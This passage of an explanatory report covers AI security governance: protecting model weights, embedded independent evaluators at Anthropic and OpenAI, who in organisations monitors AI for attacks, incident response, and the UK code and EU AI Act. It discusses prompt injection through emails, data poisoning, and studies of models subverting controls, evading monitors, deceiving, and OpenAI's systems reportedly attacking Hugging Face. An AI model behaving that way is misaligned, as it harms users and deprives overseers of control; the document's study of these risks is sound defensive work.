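The three companies didn't need Claude's weights, but a thief who had them could run the model itself instead of an imitation. No binding standard covers how developers should protect weights against the most capable spies. The most detailed attempt at a standard is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, though this doesn't imply their endorsement.

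The main idea is to keep the most valuable models on a network with no outside connections. Within it, the weights would stay in separate enclaves that run only approved and signed code, and hardware would limit how fast data can leave. The limit works because weights are very large files. If a model took up one terabyte and the link carried one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than eleven days, even if every other defence had failed. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media. Staff who enter the most sensitive areas without an escort would need the highest of five levels of vetting and could not work there alone. Two people would have to approve critical operations.

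Thiergart and colleagues also address poisoned data, which they treat as a supply-chain problem, like a tampered computer chip. Outside material would stay in an isolated area until automated tools and human reviewers had examined it. They admit that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that the standard depends on research breakthroughs that may not come.

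These protections would be expensive, and the limits on data transfer might rule out training one model across several distant sites. The task force wants developers to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into operation within six months of deciding to. The level is meant mainly for developers whose models do AI research internally, so the insurer's assistant, which has to be reachable over the internet, would run on a less secure system.

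### Marking their own work

The developer decides what counts as an attack, how to test for it, how many false alarms to tolerate and what to publish. A company has stronger reasons to publicise an attack in which a rival copied its model than one in which its safeguards missed the theft of a customer's files. The number of published cases is therefore a poor measure of how well a safeguards team works.

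Developers can reply that only they have the records, and that full publication would expose customers and help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, proposes addressing this by giving outsiders deep access to confidential information and letting them publish their conclusions. The company began by giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within set categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

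Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They saw only the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes but kept all their conclusions.

METR's deeper access to Anthropic led to heavier redaction of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but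 they have to rely on METR's account of what that evidence showed.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says plainly in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to that. Its six-week pilot starts in early December. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on requests for further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an uncut version of its findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

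Conversations with OpenAI employees are also contentious. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

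Some critics doubt that any such arrangement can work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The essay appeared in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto over the METR team, but its point about authority still applies. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for a regulator and the bank can't remove them.

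Funding is a related problem. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It aims to publish a proposal on government support for such evaluators by 15 December.

For the insurer, the more basic difficulty is that these four assessors are mostly examining what a model might do by itself, rather than adversarial attacks on it. OpenAI's first assessments cover models "during training and internal use", rather than while customers are using them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) examines whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. Transluce is checking the company's tests for deception and similar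 conduct, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models as they train. The timing helps explain this focus, since Altman made the promise after OpenAI's own systems had attacked Hugging Face.

Two parts of these programmes are more relevant to attacks by outsiders. METR recently tried to find weaknesses in OpenAI's monitors, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on another test. The monitors are designed to detect misconduct by the model, but some of their weaknesses may also matter when an attacker has taken control of it. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work includes red-teaming models and testing their safeguards. Such tests could show whether a classifier detects a known kind of prompt injection, but not whether anyone acts on the alert during a real attack.

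Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can report incidents, which might include an attack on a customer. But none of the published remits includes checking how the safeguards team handles live attacks. An outsider might have to read customers' prompts to check this thoroughly, and many customers would refuse to allow that. A less intrusive method would be to send harmless test attacks through ordinary accounts, without warning the safeguards team, and measure how long the team takes to notice them.

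## Monitoring inside the organisations that use AI

A developer may flag the attack on the insurer's assistant, but only the insurer's staff know which files matter and can cut off the assistant's access to them. Organisations give this job to different people. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the chief information officer (CIO), the executive in charge of computer systems, is often responsible for it, while the security team usually leads the work. Nobody can do the job properly without a log of prompts, and the surveys also suggest that most organisations don't keep one.

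The job of monitoring AI systems for attacks falls to different teams in different organisations. If a bank's data scientists built the model that scores its card payments for fraud, they know how it normally behaves and may be the first to see its accuracy fall, but they may have no experience of investigating intruders. The CISO's team has that experience but may not know what a normal score looks like. A hospital is more likely to buy software that reads scans, so the CIO's department installs it and the supplier maintains the model. A ministry may have a governance committee that approves uses of AI. If the committee meets once a month, it can decide who should monitor a chatbot but can't do the monitoring itself. If a department signs up for a tool without telling anyone, nobody is responsible for monitoring it.

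### Early studies

In 2020 hardly any organisations monitored their AI systems for attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, interviewed the head of model development and the person responsible for security at 28 organisations. All 28 said the security of AI was important to their business, but 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer were not securing their machine-learning systems. The remaining three of the 28, all government bodies, didn't answer satisfactorily. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, presumably by including those three.

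Only six organisations, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was more worried about malicious software and fraudulent emails, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular machine-learning toolkits were already secure against such attacks. Ten organisations rented machine learning as a service, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

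The interviews left out start-ups and covered mostly American and European organisations. But 22 of the 28 worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where one would expect more attention to security than elsewhere, so the rest of the economy was probably no better prepared.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues gave 139 practitioners an anonymous questionnaire, and 24 of them (17.3%) reported that somebody had circumvented an AI system at work. The researchers found that only five of the 24 descriptions concerned attacks on a model, three about fooling a model and two about poisoning. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Of the other descriptions, six were data breaches, four were ordinary attacks such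 as criminals using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify.

Even the five are doubtful. Two of them concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported these cases doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. So people who worked with these systems could see that something had gone wrong but could not tell whether it was an attack, which a monitoring team has to determine.

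Grosse and colleagues also found that the number of defences in an organisation was related to its experience of attacks, its expectation of further attacks and how long it had used AI. They found no such relation with its size. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through their own contacts and online communities. Nine people declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little or that the subject didn't concern them, so the sample may make industry look better informed than it was. The survey also predates ChatGPT and most of the assistants that organisations now have to watch.

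A more recent study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals and found that a background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning was not. This hints that a security department would take monitoring more seriously than a machine-learning department. The contrast is weak, because one of the two tests for a machine-learning background narrowly missed statistical significance (0.056 against the usual threshold of 0.05), and one more participant could have changed the result. The researchers also recruited some of the 12 at a cybersecurity conference in 2023, three years before the paper appeared.

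In the academic half of the study, 15 students tried two exercises, one of which was to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. All 15 were already security enthusiasts, but a bank could try a similar exercise with its data scientists at little cost.

### Who has the job now

Acuvity, a company that sells AI security software, put the question directly in August and September 2025. It asked about 275 senior managers at American organisations with at least 500 employees who had primary responsibility for AI security. Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025), a reissue of the survey by another security company, gives these answers:

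| Who has primary responsibility | Share of organisations |
|---|---:|
| CIO or IT department | 29% |
| Chief data officer | 17.4% |
| Infrastructure or operations team | 15% |
| CISO or security department | 14.5% |
| Chief technology officer or engineering | 12.3% |
| Shared | 10.1% |

CIOs rank first because they typically oversee the adoption of new technology, according to The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders*. Acuvity emphasised the CISO's fourth place, but in a sample of this size the gap between third and fourth is one or two respondents. Acuvity's report is also careless in places, stating in its key findings that 39% of organisations lack any form of AI governance when its own chart shows 3%.

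Another survey from the same summer seems to contradict it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that in 53% of organisations, security teams take the lead in protecting AI. The alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes in various countries. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

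The two results may be compatible because the surveys asked different questions. Acuvity asked who was responsible for AI security, while the alliance's figure is about who takes the lead in protection. A CIO can be responsible while the security team does the work, and where the CISO reports to the CIO, a respondent could reasonably have chosen "CIO or IT department" for both. Acuvity's sample also included CIOs and chief data officers, while the alliance's consisted of IT and security staff, who may see their own department's role most clearly. Neither survey checked the answers against what happens during an attack.

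Other evidence also suggests that the work is moving towards security teams. Hospitality Net's *CISO Benchmark Report Finds AI Driving New Era of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that 70% of CISOs in retail and hospitality have had AI added to their responsibilities. Their colleagues may not agree that it belongs there, since 73% of organisations in a HiddenLayer survey (2026) reported internal conflict over who owns AI security controls. In the company's previous report, 76% described an "ongoing internal debate" about this, so little seems to have changed. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that potential customers are confused.

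IANS, a research and advisory firm for security leaders, and the recruitment firm Artico Search surveyed 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. Steve Martano, who works with both firms, said that most data on AI risk comes from vendors, whereas this survey represents the people who advise companies on it. That is fair, but IANS also has a commercial interest, since CISOs are its customers. IANS's *The CISO's Expanding AI Mandate* (2026) argues that "the AI mission belongs to the CISO". The survey also excludes organisations that don't have a CISO.

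Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*, reports that 74% of the CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years said their organisation had clearly defined who owned AI governance, compared with 40% of the pessimists. The optimists were also more likely to control the budget for AI security (81% against 50%) and to have a fully staffed team (41% against 9%). This doesn't prove that naming an owner makes an organisation safer, because better resources may also explain the CISOs' optimism.

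### Adding AI to a security operations centre

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed the tools periodically and 24% assessed them only once. The survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* (2026). Such an assessment can reveal that the insurer's assistant is able to open settlement files, but somebody still has to notice when a stranger's email makes it open one.

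A security operations centre that takes on this work needs an inventory, logs, detection rules and a response plan. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, covers all four in detail. OASIS Open's announcement of the guide, *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (November 2025), lists Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several security companies among the sponsors. Employees of Cisco and Trend Micro led the work. Many of the companies behind the guide sell AI or products to protect it.

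**Inventory.** CoSAI recommends listing every model in use with its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. For the insurer's assistant, a useful entry would also include the mailboxes and files it can open, the ways it can send data out, and the name of someone who can switch it off. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), which reports on the 113 CISOs, found that 60% of organisations keep a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audit their inventory. Only 21% keep a dedicated list of the accounts that software, including AI agents, uses to log in. 56% use web filtering or similar tools to detect and block unapproved AI tools, but only 29% regularly search their logs for signs of AI use.

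**Logging.** CoSAI's list of what to record includes the time, the user, the full prompt and answer, the model version, the documents the system fetched and every tool it used. A session identifier ties these together. Without one, the insurer's analysts would have separate lists of emails, opened files and outgoing requests, with no way to tell that three of the entries belong to the same theft. Only 31% of the organisations in the IANS survey log and monitor prompts. James Perry, who leads incident response at the security company CrowdStrike, described AI infrastructure as "often unlogged" in an abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop. CoSAI also calls for privacy controls on full logs, because they may contain sensitive data such as patients' details in a hospital's prompts.

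**Detection rules.** With the logs in one place, analysts can write rules that raise an alert. An unusual volume of text going in and out of a model may mean somebody is copying it. An unapproved model version may mean somebody has swapped the model. For detecting prompt injection, CoSAI suggests classifiers, comparisons with known attacks and complaints from users, who may notice odd behaviour before any program does. Each rule adds false alarms, so the team has to measure normal use before it sets a threshold. In the IANS survey, 19% of organisations had defences that detect prompt injection. About 71% had never tested their AI systems with adversarial attacks, and 37% said such testing wasn't a priority. Most therefore have little evidence that their rules would work. Adrian Sanabria, an adviser at IANS, recommends running these tests automatically whenever the organisation deploys a new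 version, as programmers do with ordinary code.

The right first response to an attack depends on how the system works. CoSAI recommends stricter input checks for a simple chatbot and a memory reset for one that remembers past conversations. For a system that searches a collection of documents, the team should isolate the suspect source. For an agent such as the insurer's assistant, the team should disable its tools, so that it can't send more files but can still summarise email.

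Few organisations have practised halting an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people and found that 56% didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Only 12% said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Compare the Cloud reported that among the 681 European respondents, 21% said they could halt a system within half an hour, and 20% couldn't say who would be accountable if it caused harm. Some respondents work in auditing or privacy and may not know about a procedure that the security team has, but one of them may well be the first to notice a problem in an emergency.

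Public bodies can start from an existing plan. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan* is a template, with a blank for the agency's name, that adapts NIST's guidance on computer security incidents. A ministry could fill it in, although the names and telephone numbers it added would matter more than the template's text.

### Which role acts at each step

CoSAI's framework includes an example of how to divide work during an incident. It distinguishes the person who does a task from the person who is accountable for it and has the final say. The incident commander directs the response.

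| Step | Does the work | Accountable | Gives advice | Kept informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | AI engineer | Incident commander | – | Legal, communications |
| Investigate | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications |
| Take the model offline | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal | Communications |
| Tell people outside | Communications | Legal | Incident commander | AI engineer |
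| Write the review | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications | – |

In the insurer's case, the process might begin with a program that scans incoming material for hidden instructions. Under CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection, the next step depends on where the instruction came from. If a user typed it, the system suspends the session and asks a person to review it. If it was in a document the model retrieved, presumably including an email, the system filters the document or checks it more strictly. If it was in an agent's own settings, the system takes the agent offline. In each case, the security operations centre then receives an alert. But an email that reads like routine business, as in EchoLeak, might never trigger the playbook.

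Suppose an email to an insurer's AI assistant does contain a malicious instruction. The AI engineer checks whether the instruction had any effect, finds that the settlement file has gone, and declares an incident on the incident commander's authority. Before anyone changes the system, the team should copy the logs and the assistant's memory and settings, because resetting the assistant can destroy evidence. Rerunning the email later is no substitute, since the model may answer differently. After consulting the lawyers, the commander decides whether to take the assistant offline. Communications staff write what the insurer tells customers and regulators, and legal staff are accountable for it. Within one or two weeks of the incident's end, everyone meets to review what happened, focusing on fixing the system rather than finding a culprit.

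This arrangement depends heavily on the AI engineer, who does the work in four of the five steps. The insurer rents its assistant and may not employ an AI engineer. The nearest equivalent might be the IT administrator who connected the assistant to the mailboxes, who would need the supplier's help to find out what the model had received. The bank has AI engineers, but the person who investigates the fraud model may be the person who built it, and in CoSAI's example nobody else is accountable for the investigation.

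The example doesn't settle the argument between CIOs and CISOs either, because it doesn't specify which department the incident commander comes from. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the example. A second matrix, for running the playbooks inside a security operations centre, makes product managers accountable for defining how severe an incident is. Someone whose job is to keep a product running has a reason to call an attack minor, so the insurer might prefer the CISO to make that decision. The same matrix assigns the centre's staff to connect the playbooks to their automated tools but makes nobody accountable for that work.

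CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises in which staff talk through an imagined attack. An exercise based on the settlement file would expose most of these gaps in an afternoon.

### A dedicated team or the existing one

Organisations that accept the job still have to decide whether to create a team for it. CoSAI (2025), in a post introducing its framework, advises them to establish "specialized response teams". The Microsoft interviews offer some support for this approach, since only five of 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on models. A prompt injection may involve no malicious file or stolen password, so an analyst could follow the usual procedure, find nothing and close the case. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) calls a strong capability for responding to cyber incidents an important foundation but warns that "undue reliance" on it may backfire in some AI incidents. Proofpoint,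 which has a commercial interest because it sells new tools, goes further and argues that organisations can't secure AI by extending the tools they have.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, propose a more modest version with eight roles for keeping machine learning secure. Seven are familiar jobs, such as data scientist and software engineer, with security duties added. The only new one is an engineer who would monitor running models, test them and respond to incidents. The researchers try out their framework on a pedestrian-detection system, but their experiments examine the trade-off between security measures and performance and don't compare ways of organising staff.

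One argument for extending the existing team is that much of the work stays the same. Microsoft argues that most fundamentals of incident response, such as containing the damage first and communicating openly, still hold for AI, though teams need new skills and new kinds of logs. NIST seems to agree about attacks. Slides for its workshop set out plans to update existing cybersecurity practice to cover attacks on AI, and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

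A separate team would also be expensive. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, or about five once holidays are included. The insurer might face one real attack a month, so it would be paying five specialists to wait for it while its existing analysts already work through the night. Money for new staff is also scarce. Hospitality Net reports that only 35% of the CISOs in its survey planned to add full-time staff in 2026, and that most expected to keep the team they had.

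A separate team would also see less. The insurer's existing centre probably already watches its email, file access and network traffic, and AI specialists in another department would have to ask for those records while the attacker was still at work. But the CISO can't protect the assistant alone. Deloitte notes that CISOs now have to work across decisions they don't own, and at the insurer somebody else may have decided which files the assistant can open.

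None of these sources measures whether a dedicated team catches more attacks, so organisations have to choose without that data. The insurer seems better served by its existing team, with at least one member who understands the assistant and has the authority to disable its tools at night. The bank has more reason to hire specialists, because it trains its own fraud model and an ordinary security analyst may not know how to search the training data for signs of poisoning.

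## How responsibility is divided between developer and deployer

Only the developer can retrain the model that followed instructions in a stranger's email, but it doesn't know which of the insurer's files are confidential. The insurer's analysts can switch off the assistant's tools, so each company could reasonably expect the other to prevent the next attack. For an office assistant like this one, suppliers' guidance, voluntary codes and contracts mainly determine who does what, because the European Union's main rules on attacks against AI cover only certain systems and mostly don't apply yet.

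### A division borrowed from cloud computing

When companies first moved their software to the cloud, they weren't sure whether they or the cloud provider were responsible for breaches. Both turned out to be, according to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026). Cloud providers now publish charts that assign each security task to the provider or the customer, depending on the service. A customer that rents bare machines must secure everything it installs on them. A customer that subscribes to finished software has far less to do, but Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* still makes it responsible for its data, devices, accounts and identities.

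Microsoft's *Adapting security for AI* applies the same idea to AI by separating the platform that runs the model from the application around it and from the way people use it. A company that builds its own model on Microsoft's machines has to secure the model, the data and the application. With a finished product such as Copilot, the customer is still responsible for how employees use the service and for the data that goes in and comes out. The "use" category includes user training, access rights and data governance.

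A supplier that draws up a chart dividing responsibilities between itself and its customers has an interest in assigning itself few of them. The chart can still help a customer who assumes the supplier handles everything, as one respondent did in Microsoft's 2020 interviews.

The cloud comparison works best when one party is responsible for a fault. A customer who leaves a database open to the public made the mistake and can correct it. In a prompt injection, the application passes the email to the model, the model follows the instructions in it, and the insurer's settings let the assistant open the file. Every part may be working as its owner intended. Security Boulevard notes that vulnerabilities in modern software often span several layers and involve users' behaviour as well as the code.

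ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI* likens the company that supplies a model to a car manufacturer, which builds the engine and sets its limits. This comparison understates the responsibility of a developer that hosts its own model. Unlike a car manufacturer, such a developer is involved every time its product is used. It receives every prompt and can change the model while customers are using it.

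### Six places to act

Dividing responsibility more finely than Microsoft does makes it easier to see who could have stopped the attack on the insurer. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) assigns many of the tasks, using "system operator" for what most other documents call a deployer.

Only the organisation that trains a model can choose and clean the training data. The code therefore asks developers to record where and when they obtained public data, including the address of each web page. The stated reason is that poisoned data will probably be discovered after training, "if at all". A developer that hears about a poisoned page can then check the record to see whether it used that page.

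The developer can also train the model to resist hidden instructions, while a deployer can only test the model and choose a different one if the results are bad. Under the code, developers must test a model's security before releasing it, and operators must test their system before deploying it, with the developer's support.

Either side can run filters, so each may assume that the other has done it. The developer's filter encounters attacks on many customers, while the insurer can tailor its filter to its own business, for example by treating any request to send out a settlement file as suspicious. Under the code, both developers and operators should make sure that a system can withstand adversarial attacks. The one specific task for developers here is to limit how heavily outside customers can query a model, so that attackers find it harder to copy.

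Whoever writes the application decides how an email reaches the model and what happens to the model's answer. The code defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model or a system, so if the insurer wrote the assistant's software, it would count as both a developer and a system operator.

Connected tools and user permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. Under the code, both developer and deployer should give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs to function. In practice the insurer has to decide what access is needed, because the developer can't know whether an assistant that sorts claims needs to open settlement files.

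The parties who can act change with the way the insurer obtains its model:

| Layer | Hosted model, insurer's own application | Model inside bought software | Open-weight model on insurer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer | Developer | Developer before release, insurer for any further training |
| Model | Developer | Developer | Insurer, starting from the released version |
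| Filters | Developer and insurer | Developer and software seller | Insurer |
| Application | Insurer | Software seller | Insurer |
| Connected tools | Insurer | Software seller builds them, insurer switches them on | Insurer |
| User permissions | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

The insurer's position is most awkward when it buys software. It may be able to do little more than switch features on or off, and when it reports a strange answer, the seller may have to ask a developer that the insurer has no contract with. EchoLeak was simpler because Microsoft both sold Copilot and ran it. Customers were responsible for the data at risk, but only Microsoft could fix the flaw. The UK code probably doesn't cover companies that resell models without developing or deploying them.

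An insurer that runs an open-weight model controls almost everything, including tasks it may have no staff qualified to do. The developer can publish a safer version but can't replace the copy on the insurer's machines. The UK government acknowledges that some of the developers' duties are less applicable to open-source models. Operators take on some of the responsibility instead. If they choose a poorly documented or poorly secured model, they have to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add their own controls. An insurer that trains the model further also becomes a developer.

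### What the UK code leaves open

The code often makes developers and system operators jointly responsible without ranking them. Eight of its nine principles on design and development apply primarily to both, sometimes along with "data custodians", who control the data a system uses. The ninth, on documentation, applies to developers alone. Joint responsibility is realistic for most of these tasks, but each side could blame the other after an attack.

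Responsibility for monitoring is clearer. The law firm Ashurst summarises the maintenance part of the code as requiring developers to supply security updates and operators to monitor how their systems behave. The operator understands the business but often lacks the full text of prompts and answers, so the insurer could follow the code and still miss the email.

One provision is particularly relevant to prompt injection. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it has to tell the system operators, who have to tell the people using the system. The warnings should describe the risk and its possible effects, and recommend what to do. Since no developer has found a complete defence against prompt injection, every operator should be receiving such a warning. But the provision doesn't mention threats that a developer could resolve and chooses not to.

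In a 2024 government consultation, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan for a code followed by a standard. The standard, TS 104 223, comes from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and has an accompanying guide, TR 104 128 (Hunton, *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*). A standard doesn't bind anyone by itself, but a buyer can name it in a contract, which is more precise than asking a supplier for "appropriate security".

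The documents are harder to combine because they use different terms. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) equates the UK's developers and system operators with the EU's "providers" and "deployers", but the match is only approximate. A company that adapts a model for its own staff is a developer in the UK, regardless of how EU law classifies it. In May 2026 eight organisations, including NIST and the Coalition for Secure AI, formed MOSAIC to reconcile such guidance. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) describes the existing frameworks as confusing and often conflicting. The group's first task is to simplify the terminology.

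### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act sets part of this division in law, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and access to essential services, and AI inside certain regulated products. An assistant that sorts an insurer's email probably isn't high-risk. If it isn't, three of the four articles below would not help the insurer, even once all four apply.

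| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Make the system resistant to attack | Postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Monitor it, warn the provider, keep logs | Postponed to the same dates |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Test the model with attacks and protect it | Applicable since 2 August 2025 |
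| 72 | Provider of a high-risk system | Monitor the system after sale | Applicable since 2 August 2026, with little to apply to |

The European Union enacted the postponement in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Legislators said the technical standards and national authorities were late. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm summary, gives the earlier date for stand-alone systems and the later one for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

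Article 15 has the EU AI Act's most direct language on adversarial attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The list doesn't mention prompt injection, though a stranger who injects prompts through a malicious email is clearly an unauthorised third party. A jailbreak is harder to classify because the attacker may be a customer who is authorised to use the system. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55 and try to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research.

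If a provider's AI system is also subject to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements when it satisfies the relevant conditions of that law. This spares companies a second assessment. Whether it protects anyone from hidden instructions depends on how well the assessors of ordinary digital products understand such attacks.

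The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must monitor a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and stop using it. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months, which would have covered most of the period when EchoLeak was unpatched. But this duty applies only to logs "under their control", so it doesn't cover prompts that only the model's developer stores. For banks and insurers subject to internal governance rules under financial services law, following those rules counts as monitoring, even though the rules may not have been written to address hidden instructions.

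Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72*, providers must collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life. Some of that data may come from deployers, who may notice problems that never show up in the provider's records. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* dates the start of this duty to 2 August 2026, because the postponement of other requirements left out Article 72. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with Article 15 and related requirements. Those requirements, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers may therefore be unsure what to monitor, and the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until 2 September 2027.

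Many high-risk systems will stay exempt after the new dates, because the rules apply to a system put on the market before then only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers replace their models every few months, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

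Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* says providers must test these models with adversarial attacks and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's AI Office has had its full enforcement role since 2 August 2026, a date the amendments left unchanged, according to ComplexDiscovery. Article 55 is the most likely of the four articles to apply to the developer behind the insurer's assistant. But the testing is meant to find "systemic" risks, which can spread at scale and harm the public or the EU market. A hidden instruction that worked on every company using the model might be a systemic risk, but one stolen settlement file is not.

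According to IPEX, the Commission plans to issue more guidelines, including one on responsibilities along the AI value chain, meaning the series of companies between the model's developer and its final user.

### What is left to the contract

Until then, the insurer's protection depends heavily on its agreements with suppliers. The UK code recommends that contracts with cloud companies support the code's security requirements, including the plan for handling incidents. Where someone else is responsible for a risk inside an operator's systems, the operator should also get assurance that they can deal with it.

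The AI Act will go further for high-risk systems. Under the amended Article 25, a company that builds such a system on somebody else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the company needs to meet its legal duties. Free open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. Breaking this rule can lead to a fine, but the rule, like Articles 15 and 26, has been postponed until December 2027 or August 2028.

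Another part of Article 25 covers companies that turn an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell them about the system's known limitations and ways of failing, and give them access for testing. But it can avoid both obligations by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Cautious providers will probably do this, since it takes only one sentence in the terms.

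Suppliers' terms on data retention also affect who can investigate an attack. Anthropic requires data to be kept for 30 days for its most capable models, so it would have records to hand over. An insurer that chose OpenAI's zero retention to protect its claimants' privacy would have to keep its own copy of the prompts in order to investigate.

The insurer will learn more by asking how the developer handles specific incidents than by asking whether it takes security seriously. If the developer's classifier flags the email on a Saturday, whom does the developer call, and how soon? Can the insurer get the text that the model received, or only a notice that something happened? The contract should also require the developer to give notice before changing the model, since a new version may fail tests that the old one passed. And it should say who pays for an investigation, since neither side will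 want to start that discussion after the file has been lost.

A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small insurer that signs up online will usually have to accept the supplier's standard ones.

### Google and the invisible instructions

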